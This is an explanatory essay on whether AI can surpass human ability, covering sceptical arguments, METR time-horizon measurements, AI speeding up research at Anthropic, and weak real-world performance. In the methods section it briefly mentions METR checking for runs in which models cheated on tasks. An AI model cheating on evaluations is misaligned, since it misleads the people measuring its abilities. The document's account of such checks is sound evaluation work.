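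Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that this makes them generally intelligent. A high score may go along with a wider set of abilities in people, but we can't assume that it does in a machine. AI models' benchmark results do tend to rise together, so one high score is some evidence of others, but it isn't proof, especially of abilities that no benchmark covers.

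Assessing danger therefore means testing each decisive ability directly. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that in 2024, models that could solve complex physics problems couldn't reliably count the r's in "strawberry". That failure was no guide to how well they could hack, and Mythos Preview's hacking scores don't show that it could deceive a large organisation for months. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026), a paper from Google, argues for charting each model's strengths and weaknesses in detail. Testers would also have to keep revising their list of decisive abilities because, as Carlsmith notes, the tasks that bring power can change dramatically with technology and society.

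## Are there limits that would keep AI at or near the human level?

Some sceptics think limits in logic, mathematics, physics or biology will keep AI from ever becoming dangerously good at the abilities that bring power. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts such arguments by the limit they propose. A task might be impossible for any computer, it might take a computer impossibly long, or a program might be able to do it quickly but be unable to learn it from a realistic amount of data. Guerzhoy finds that many sceptical arguments are about learning, including some that appear to propose a stronger limit.

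### Gödel's theorem

The oldest of these arguments comes from logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of axioms can settle every question about whole numbers, provided that a program can list everything the axioms prove. Axioms are consistent if they never lead to a contradiction. For any such system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a sentence G that in effect reads "F cannot prove this sentence". If F proved G, it would contradict itself. So if F is consistent, it can't prove G, which means G is true.

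The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1959 that Gödel's theorem shows no machine can fully represent a human mind. A computer that proves theorems works like a system F, so there is a sentence G that it can't prove. But a human mathematician, he said, can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.

The physicist Roger Penrose later developed another version, which Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* sets out in steps:

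1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound. So is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F.
3. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ can't prove that sentence.

I would then know something that F′ can't prove, so F can't have captured all my reasoning after all.

Both versions assume that people are consistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* lists this assumption first among the objections, and Hilary Putnam objected to it when Lucas first told him the argument. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and a machine can prove that too. To do better than the machine, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. That may be possible for the axioms of arithmetic, but a system that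 captured everything a mathematician would accept would be so complicated that nobody could simply see that it was consistent.

Mathematicians also make mistakes about consistency. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms he took to be laws of logic, until Bertrand Russell showed in 1902 that the axioms were inconsistent. Stanisław Krajewski, a philosopher at the University of Warsaw, has proved that every variant of the argument leads to circular reasoning, inconsistency or accepting a false statement.

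Even a sound version of the argument would have little bearing on superhuman AI. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis without first having to prove its own consistency, and an AI wouldn't need such a proof to hack a bank or design a drug either. Penrose also doesn't rule out every kind of machine. According to Guerzhoy, he thinks human thought may be a computational process in some sense, though not one that a Turing machine could carry out. If so, someone might build a different kind of machine that could.

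### Learning from human behaviour

In a newer argument, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that thinking is computation and that a program as intelligent as a person could exist. But in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they say they have proved that no one could find such a program by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer called Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behaviour. Each item pairs a situation s, written as a string of n bits, with something a person might do in it. Ingenia can use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that chooses a humanlike behaviour slightly more often than chance:

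Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s contains those a person might show in situation s. The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Suppose a person might show 2 of 10 possible behaviours, so random guessing succeeds 20% of the time. If situations are 100 bits long and the margin is 1/n², Ingenia's program needs to succeed only 20.01% of the time. The method also doesn't have to find such a program on every attempt.

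Van Rooij and her co-authors call this problem AI-by-Learning. To show that it is hard, they argue that anyone who could solve it efficiently could also solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, for which a 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara rules out any efficient method. In Perfect-vs-Chance, one receives n-bit inputs, each with a yes-or-no answer, and a promise. Either some short, fast program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than flipping a coin. The challenge is to say which. With Ingenia's method, one could do it like this:

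1. Treat the inputs as situations and the answers as behaviours, and give them to Ingenia's method.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

If Ingenia's method were efficient, this procedure would be too, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So no efficient method of this kind exists if, as most computer scientists assume, the hardest problems in a class called NP have no efficient solution. The time needed must grow faster than any fixed power of n. If it doubled with every extra bit, for example, 100-bit situations would take about 10^30 steps. van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that resembles a human mind only superficially.

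Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the first step of this procedure. Ingenia's data come from people, but the data in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any process that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learns human behaviour well might fail on data that have nothing to do with people, and the procedure would then fail. The proof does show that no efficient method can learn every pattern that a fast program could produce, but computer scientists had accepted that for decades.

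The proof has a gap, because the same reasoning would imply that no computer can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. Neural networks learned to do this in 2012. The reasoning would even rule out learning to tell dark images from light ones.

A sound proof that human behaviour isn't learnable would have to use facts about that behaviour. Human behaviour is highly structured (chess players' moves obey the rules of chess, for instance), and a learner suited to this structure might succeed where a general one fails. Guerzhoy considers whether encryption could repair the proof. People can encrypt messages by hand, and nobody could learn to predict the encrypted messages without the key. But people do such work with pen and paper, and prediction might be much easier for a learner that saw their intermediate steps. Guerzhoy claims only that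 nobody has proved human behaviour unlearnable, not that it is learnable.

Other hardness results have had little effect on engineers for a similar reason. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a 1992 theorem about a tiny neural network with two hidden units. Deciding whether any setting of its weights fits a given set of examples is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NP. Yet companies routinely train networks with billions of weights. The theorem is about the worst case, and *Samplability makes learning easier* (2025) suggests that the worst cases may be so hard to find that they never come up in practice. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, goes too far when it says that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. A proof about the particular tasks people care about would be very useful, but no one has one.

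The conclusion of van Rooij and colleagues also fits poorly with what AI systems do. They say that existing systems fail to meet even Ingenia's standard and look humanlike only because the tests are lax. But that standard is barely above chance, and language models choose a reply that a person might give far more often than random selection would. The theorem concerns what happens as situations become more complex, so success in short conversations can't refute it. Still, models now complete software tasks that take people more than a day, and they perform far above chance on these.

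In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds that a physical process has already produced human minds. If no physical process could do so efficiently, then either the standard assumption about NP is false or our existence was an exponentially unlikely accident. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks minds are intractable to produce by any means, but a weaker one to van Rooij, since evolution didn't work by studying recordings of human behaviour.

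Finally, Ingenia's standard rewards systems for resembling people. AlphaGo won a game in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol after playing a move that it estimated a human would choose one time in ten thousand. A test of humanlike behaviour would count that move as a probable mistake.

### Complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that AGI is mathematically impossible. They say that computers can only run algorithms, and that algorithms can only implement mathematical models. In their view, human intelligence comes from a complex system, a living body in a changing environment, and no one can model such a system adequately, so no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

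Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the argument using the idea of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. In their example of a process that isn't ergodic, a gambler's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 in each round, with equal chances. If four gamblers each start with $100 and each gets a different one of the four possible sequences over two rounds, they end up with $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their average has risen to about $110, but three of the four have lost money. Over many rounds, almost everyone's money shrinks towards zero, while a few who win very large amounts keep the average growing.

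Machine learning relies on future data resembling its training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings keep producing situations that no past sample represents, so a low error rate in training doesn't guarantee good performance later.

Landgrebe and Smith also answer two standard replies. The first is that neural networks can approximate any continuous function. They accept this theorem but point out that it doesn't guarantee that training will find the right network, and that it assumes a fixed function to approximate. The second is that a computer could in principle simulate a brain, since a brain is a physical object. They agree that the mind is physical, but object that a simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10^26 particles, which nobody could measure. They add that even an exact simulation would follow only one of the brain's possible paths and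 would be no better at predicting an open environment.

That last point undermines their case, because a person's brain also follows only one path through life and can't predict an open environment either. If an exact simulation did no better than the original, it would be just as intelligent.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that nobody can model a human brain to the claim that nobody can build a machine with the same abilities. Engineers built aircraft without modelling birds in full. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond suitably to new situations "without any preparation", and they say human brains have this ability. Brains manage this without a complete mathematical model of the world, so such a model can't be necessary. Landgrebe and Smith would need to show why brains can get by with partial knowledge and learned habits when no algorithm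 can.

Their argument leads them to predict that tests with fresh material will show that machines can't cope with sequences absent from their training data. Much of the evidence they cite concerns leaked benchmark answers, and they concede that flawed benchmarks don't show AGI to be impossible. But leaked answers can't explain success on problems that nobody had solved. AI models have since helped to settle the Riemann hypothesis and the cycle double cover conjecture, and they have learned the unstated rules of the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. These results count strongly against the claim that machines can only handle what they have already seen, though they don't show that a machine could run a household or a government.

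### Tissue, chips and cost

Kevin Kelly's third claim, made on The Technium, is that cost will limit any attempt to reproduce human thinking in another medium. Believers in superhuman AI often cite the principle that all general-purpose computers can carry out the same computations. Kelly replies that this holds only with unlimited memory and time. Real minds have limited time to respond, he argues, and two very different machines won't do the same things equally well in real time. He concludes that only humanlike tissue will produce very humanlike thought. He expects such tissue to be expensive to grow and argues that, since people can make a baby in nine months, growing it would make less sense the closer it came to a real brain.

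Kelly is probably right that time matters, but he concludes only that large AIs on silicon will have "unhuman-like minds", which he regards as their chief advantage. A mind unlike ours can still be better than us at science or war. Time constraints also often favour silicon, since a chip goes through billions of cycles a second while a neuron fires at most several hundred times.

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that hardware limits AI progress. Computation is physical, he argued, and much of the work is moving data between memory and processors. In his view, graphics chips stopped improving much in performance per dollar around 2018, and later gains came from one-time changes such as less precise arithmetic. He also argued that steady improvement in AI takes exponentially growing resources, and he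 thought that scaling up had only one or two years left.

Dan Fu, who works on making AI software run faster on chips, replied the same month in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. He argued that current systems waste much of their hardware's capacity, and that some large training runs use only about a fifth of their chips' theoretical speed. He also noted that existing models were trained on older hardware, because it takes time to build a cluster of new chips and train a model on it.

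An example shows how much difference Fu's reply makes. Suppose every tenfold increase in computing adds 10 points to some measure of ability. If a company can increase its current spending on computing a hundredfold, it gains 20 points. Using its chips perfectly instead of at one fifth of their speed gives it another fivefold increase, which adds about 7 points. That gain is useful, but it happens only once, and each further 10 points still takes ten times as much computing. Whether progress stops below the human level depends on how many more points are needed to reach it, and on whether better methods can add some without more computing.

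Dettmers's argument could therefore justify expecting slow or expensive progress, but it can't show that superhuman AI is physically impossible. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics permits human-level thinking at low power. Models also kept improving throughout 2026, although his deadline has not fully passed.

### A ceiling on intelligence

Kelly's fourth claim is that no dimension of intelligence is infinite. He points out on The Technium that temperature, speed and other physical quantities have limits, and he expects intelligence to have one too. He asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" and suggests that the limit might instead be only slightly above us.

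Some limit surely exists but, as with Hoel's trade-offs, it could lie far above the human level. Human brains evolved under constraints that have little to do with the best possible thinking:

- A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis.
- The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. For most of human history, people had to find that energy as food.
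- The fastest nerve signals travel at around 120 metres per second, and many are far slower.

None of these three limits applies to machines. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains. A nerve signal moving at 100 metres per second takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light in a glass fibre travels about 300 kilometres in that time, so a computer that wide could pass messages from end to end as quickly as a brain does.

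The best human players of Go and chess turned out to be far below the level machines could reach. This is better evidence that AI can exceed the human level than its potential for more size, power and speed, which do not guarantee more intelligence. Elephants, for example, are larger and stronger than people but not more intelligent. People had studied Go for more than two thousand years when DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero in 2017. It started with only the rules and played against itself, and after three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. In chess, the best programs have ratings roughly 700 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak. If the two rating scales were comparable, Carlsen could expect to score about 2% against them, counting a draw as half a win.

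In other tasks, people already perform as well as possible. A careful adult plays perfect noughts and crosses, and nobody can predict a fair coin toss more than half the time. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think political forecasting and persuasion are more like the coin toss. They could be right about those two, but a general ceiling at the human level would exist only if the same were true of programming, engineering, scientific research and nearly everything else. That would be a strange coincidence, especially since people's abilities in these areas vary so much.

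Even a ceiling of this kind wouldn't keep AI at the human level. Kelly's own list of possible minds begins with one like ours that answers faster. Suppose no AI could think better than the best human scientist, but one could think 50 times as fast. It would do ten years' work in 73 days, and its owner could run a hundred thousand copies. If the copies cooperated well, they could outdo the tens of thousands of experts in Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence.

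### Diminishing returns

Several critics have argued against an intelligence explosion rather than against superhuman AI itself. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet argued that a mind's abilities depend on its body, surroundings and culture, so improving the brain alone achieves little. People owe most of what they can do to the tools and knowledge that civilisation has accumulated. He also pointed out that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods. Yet in his view it advances at a roughly steady rate, even though the number of scientists has grown enormously, because each discovery is harder than the last.

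Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superhuman AI for more than two decades, replied that brains matter a great deal even when surroundings are the same. A chimpanzee raised among people doesn't become a scientist. Science is also an imperfect comparison for an AI that improves itself. Scientists today have better telescopes than Galileo had but much the same kind of brain, whereas an AI could improve the system it thinks with.

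In an essay quoted on The Intrinsic Perspective, the writer Ted Chiang writes that plenty of people have an IQ of 130, but none has been able to raise the intelligence of someone with an IQ of 70. Erik Hoel, who shares Chiang's doubts about superintelligence, doesn't find the comparison convincing, because programmers routinely rewrite software, test the result and restore the old version if it fails, which nobody can do with a person's brain.

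The philosopher David Thorstad developed the point about diminishing returns in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). One of his examples is a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. If AI research follows the same pattern, each improvement will take more work than the last, and progress may not accelerate even when AI does the research.

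Some believers in superhuman AI accept part of this. When Kelly asked Ray Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, Kurzweil answered that each new level of ability takes an exponential increase in computing and algorithmic complexity. He expected the levels to arrive at a steady rate, and The Technium reports that he was still comfortable with 2029 as his date for human-level AI.

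Diminishing returns slow progress, but they impose a ceiling only if the gains shrink quickly enough. Suppose an AI starts at the human level, which we can call 100 points, and its first round of improvement adds 10.

| Gain in each later round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10 | 200 | 1,100 | 10,100 |
| Falls to 10/2, then 10/3, then 10/4 and so on | 129 | 152 | 175 |
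| Halves every time | 120 | 120 | 120 |

In the second row the gains keep shrinking, but the total has no upper limit. In the third row, where the gains halve each time, the total never reaches 120. An AI that started at 50 points with the same gains would never reach 70, so it would stay below the human level. Anyone arguing from diminishing returns therefore has to estimate how quickly returns diminish and how far below the human level progress begins.

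Much progress is possible despite falling returns. The number of transistors on a leading chip grew from a few thousand to tens of billions, even though each doubling took more and more researchers. Thorstad's argument is a serious challenge to anyone who expects AI to go from human level to vastly superhuman in weeks, but it gives much less reason to doubt that AI will get there over several decades.

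### What each argument would rule out

| Argument | What would follow if it were sound |
|---|---|
| Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems | No computer could match people's general intelligence |
| A ceiling at the human level (Kelly) | No AI could think better than the best people, though it could think faster and in greater numbers |
| Gödel's theorem (Lucas and Penrose) | No ordinary computer could match all human mathematical insight |
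| Van Rooij and colleagues on learning | No one could train a humanlike AI on human behaviour in a realistic time |
| Chips and scaling (Dettmers) | Further progress would soon cost too much |
| Diminishing returns (Chollet and Thorstad) | AI would improve gradually, without an explosion |
| Humanlike tissue (Kelly) | AI on silicon would think differently from people |

Only Landgrebe and Smith's argument would rule out superhuman AI altogether, and it assumes without support that matching a brain's abilities requires modelling the brain. A ceiling at the human level would rule out machines whose thinking is of higher quality than ours, but the games in which machines have overtaken us are good evidence against such a ceiling. The argument from Gödel's theorem would still allow machines to surpass people at everything that doesn't require the special insight Lucas and Penrose describe.

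Kelly's claim about tissue concerns how closely AI could resemble humans, not how capable it could be. The proof by van Rooij and colleagues is also mostly about resemblance, because Ingenia's program has to behave like a person. A repaired proof would rule out one way of building AI, but it wouldn't apply to a system that learned by playing against itself, as AlphaGo Zero did, or by checking its own proofs.

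The arguments about cost and diminishing returns are the most plausible of the seven and the most modest. They don't rule out superhuman AI in principle, but it could still take a long time to arrive if each improvement costs much more than the last and better methods don't make up the difference.

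## How fast are AI abilities growing, and what do the measurements miss?

How soon rising costs could halt AI depends on how fast it is improving. In 2017, Kevin Kelly wrote on The Technium that he saw no sign of AI's performance improving exponentially, by which he meant doubling in power at regular intervals. He said that only the resources people devoted to AI were growing that way. He had asked many AI experts for evidence about performance, and they all agreed that nobody had a metric for intelligence.

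That was a fair description of the evidence at the time. Researchers have since found ways to measure performance. The best known, METR's time horizon, measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and it has grown exponentially across models released since 2019.

### Task length in human time

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how its staff calculate one:

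1. They assemble more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score automatically.
2. They pay skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as possible, and average the times of those who succeed. For some tasks they have to use an expert's estimate instead.
3. They run the AI model six times on each task and look for runs in which it cheated.
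4. They fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. They read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and do the same for 80%.

The curve is logistic, like the one Epoch AI uses for its index of capabilities. It can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that h is two hours and k is 1, a value chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

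| Time the task takes a person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

This model's 80% horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

People often misread these figures. The two hours in a two-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies widely among tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

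METR's human times also come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer about two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need far less time.

### A shorter doubling time

METR originally estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, slightly more than tripling each year. Later estimates show faster growth. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

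| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019, METR's original estimate | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 2024, Greenblatt | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| 2025 up to August, Greenblatt | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues | 3.6 months | 10 times |

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 public models reached as much as 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. At the old rate of growth they would have reached about seven hours. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months takes about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. This is a little slower than METR's estimate, but the two horizons come from different sets of tasks, so the calculation is only a rough check.

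Some observers expected the faster growth to be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 update, attributed the faster growth to companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. Companies could expand this training quickly while it was a small part of their spending on computing. The analysis predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once the training made up a large part of that spending. The slowdown had not happened by November 2026.

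### How reliable are these figures?

Long tasks take a lot of work to create. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work. In May 2026 METR warned that its existing set of tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, because too few of the tasks were that long.

The margins of error are very wide because so few of the tasks are long. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even at the current pace, horizons would take more than a year to grow from the bottom of that range to the top, a 12-fold increase. Reports of the November results also differ. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes tasks of about a working week, well above 27 hours.

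The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger called ErnestScribbler repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If METR had overestimated all its human times by half, every model's horizon would be too long by the same proportion, so the growth from one model to the next would look the same.

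The exception would be an error that grew with task length. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, for instance, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

Multiplying the length of a task by the same factor doesn't always raise its difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth in horizons less impressive than it looks on a chart. It doesn't affect the growth since March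 2025, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes by then.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the more basic objection that AI capability has no scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same increase in temperature. The claim that capability is growing exponentially requires such a scale. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not how many times better.

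Lewis's objection defeats the claim that AI becomes twice as intelligent every few months, but not the claim that the length of software tasks AI can do doubles every few months, because length is measured in hours, which are a proper scale. Kelly asked for evidence that performance doubles regularly, and it now exists for software tasks. But his remark about inputs is still relevant, because companies have also increased their spending on AI exponentially, and the trend could slow if they can no longer afford to.

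### Extending the trend

Any projection depends heavily on the doubling time. The table starts from 27 hours in November 2026 and uses 2,000 hours as a working year.

| | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon in November 2027 | 272 hours | 89 hours |
| Horizon in November 2028 | about 2,740 hours | about 290 hours |
| Horizon reaches a working month | September 2027 | June 2028 |
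| Horizon reaches a working year | October 2028 | July 2030 |

At the two rates, AI would reach the working-year horizon on dates 21 months apart. An error in the starting point matters less. If today's true horizon were 2.3 times shorter than 27 hours, AI would need 1.2 more doublings, adding about four months at the faster rate and eight at the slower one.

Both columns assume a constant doubling time, though many forecasts built on this trend do not. The doubling time could lengthen if money or computing power runs short, or shorten further if AI speeds up AI research.

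### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion requires some ability that can be used to increase itself, and AI research is the obvious candidate. The most detailed study so far of whether AI is speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees.

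METR judged that Anthropic's models had improved on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before. Other analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. The 1.9 figure also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released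 models could see one jump, when Claude Mythos appeared, and otherwise no change of pace.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress to AI. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, instead of 2 times. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's staff also disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

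If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through better methods and larger training runs. If training runs grow only at their old rate, better methods have to arrive two to three times as fast as before. Finding them takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and computing power for experiments also grows at its old rate, researchers have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times, because researchers find the easiest ideas first. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported speedups of up to 12 times, though METR gave those answers little weight.

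The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely agreed with METR's findings but soon had doubts. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training runs as the explanation, but not faster growth in computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power to test their extra ideas.

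Tadepalli uses a model in which the pace of progress in methods is proportional to

(researchers' work)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

Suppose methods are improving 2.5 times as fast as before. The model then implies that AI makes researchers 5.3 times as productive if computing power has stayed on its old trend, but 3 times as productive if Anthropic has twice as much computing power for experiments as that trend predicts. After accounting for this extra computing power, Tadepalli concludes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

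He also doubts the speedups that staff report. He calculates that if AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep using the best AI instead of GPT-5.2. He calculates that this implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times. But GPT-5.2 was already a capable assistant, and that figure leaves out whatever help it gave.

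METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a direct experiment, gives a figure between these extremes. METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times from changing the model. This was a small pilot on one task with a clear measure of success, the kind of work AI does best.

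Tadepalli and METR agree that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic but disagree about how much. The size of the speedup matters for future progress because better models can make researchers still more productive, while a company has to pay to keep increasing its computing power faster than the old trend. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, despite a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers.

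### Beyond the best humans in mathematics

Time horizons can't measure what AI has done in mathematics, because nobody can time people on a problem that no person has solved. AI solved the Navier-Stokes problem in 2026, which asks whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases always have smooth solutions. AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Both were among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carried a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

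Results like these could be rare successes among many failures, so it helps to look at benchmark scores too. FrontierMath is a collection of original problems that typically take specialists hours or days. When it came out in November 2024, the best models solved less than 2% of them. By September 2026, the top score was 94%.

Mathematics is the clearest case of AI doing intellectual work that the best people cannot do, but it is also unusually well suited to AI. A model can practise on millions of problems, and a computer can check a formal proof without human judgement. Computers cannot check research in biology or history in this way.

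### Work without a checkable answer

The strongest evidence of fast progress comes from tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on a fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, but it had little early data for that comparison. Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell success from failure. It is hard to use where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction, according to Newsroom America.

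METR's early work found that AI did worse on messier tasks. In a follow-up study, AI's performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests, which a program can pass even if it is too badly written to use.

The gap is large inside the AI companies too. At an 80% success rate, the horizons Naam took from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found internally and 41 times as long as Google's. A benchmark horizon of ten hours would correspond to about 18 minutes at OpenAI and 15 at Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would imply.

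Part of this gap may come from how people estimate task length. METR times people who have never seen the project, while a company's staff know their own code and can do the same job much faster. If the companies used their staff's times, they would count the same task as shorter. This could explain some of the difference in level, but not slower growth.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) ran a more practical test, giving six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work and asking whether the results would be acceptable from an employee. None of the models met that standard, including the two that ranked highest on Epoch AI's own index.

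These failures show a real lack of ability, though not necessarily a permanent one, because the models attempted the work and people judged it inadequate. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but no one has a long enough record of scores on those tasks to estimate a doubling time.

### Running a business

Running a business involves many things that benchmarks leave out, such as customers who bargain and mistakes that show up only weeks later. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop lost money. Staff talked the model into giving them discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. In a second trial later that year, newer models with improved software did considerably better but still fell for some bad deals.

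The first trial showed a lack of ability in the models of early 2025, which had time horizons of about an hour. For today's models, the main problem is a lack of measurements. To find out whether AI can run companies well, someone would have to let it run many of them for months or years, and the models would be out of date by the time the results came in. A simulated business gives quicker results, but how unpredictable its customers are depends on its designers.

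### Physical work

METR's tasks all take place on a computer, so even a horizon of a working year wouldn't show that an AI could repair a boiler. The robots in Stanford's annual report failed at most household tasks, which points to a lack of ability rather than slow adoption or a badly chosen test.

Part of the difficulty is a lack of data. A language model can learn from trillions of words that people have already written, but there is no comparable record of what hands feel as they fold a shirt. Unless their makers can simulate the task accurately, robots also have to practise in real time, and they break things when they fail.

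### Productivity

There is little sign so far that AI is raising output per hour across whole economies, though one might expect it to if it can do days of skilled work in hours. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that output per hour in American businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the previous two years.

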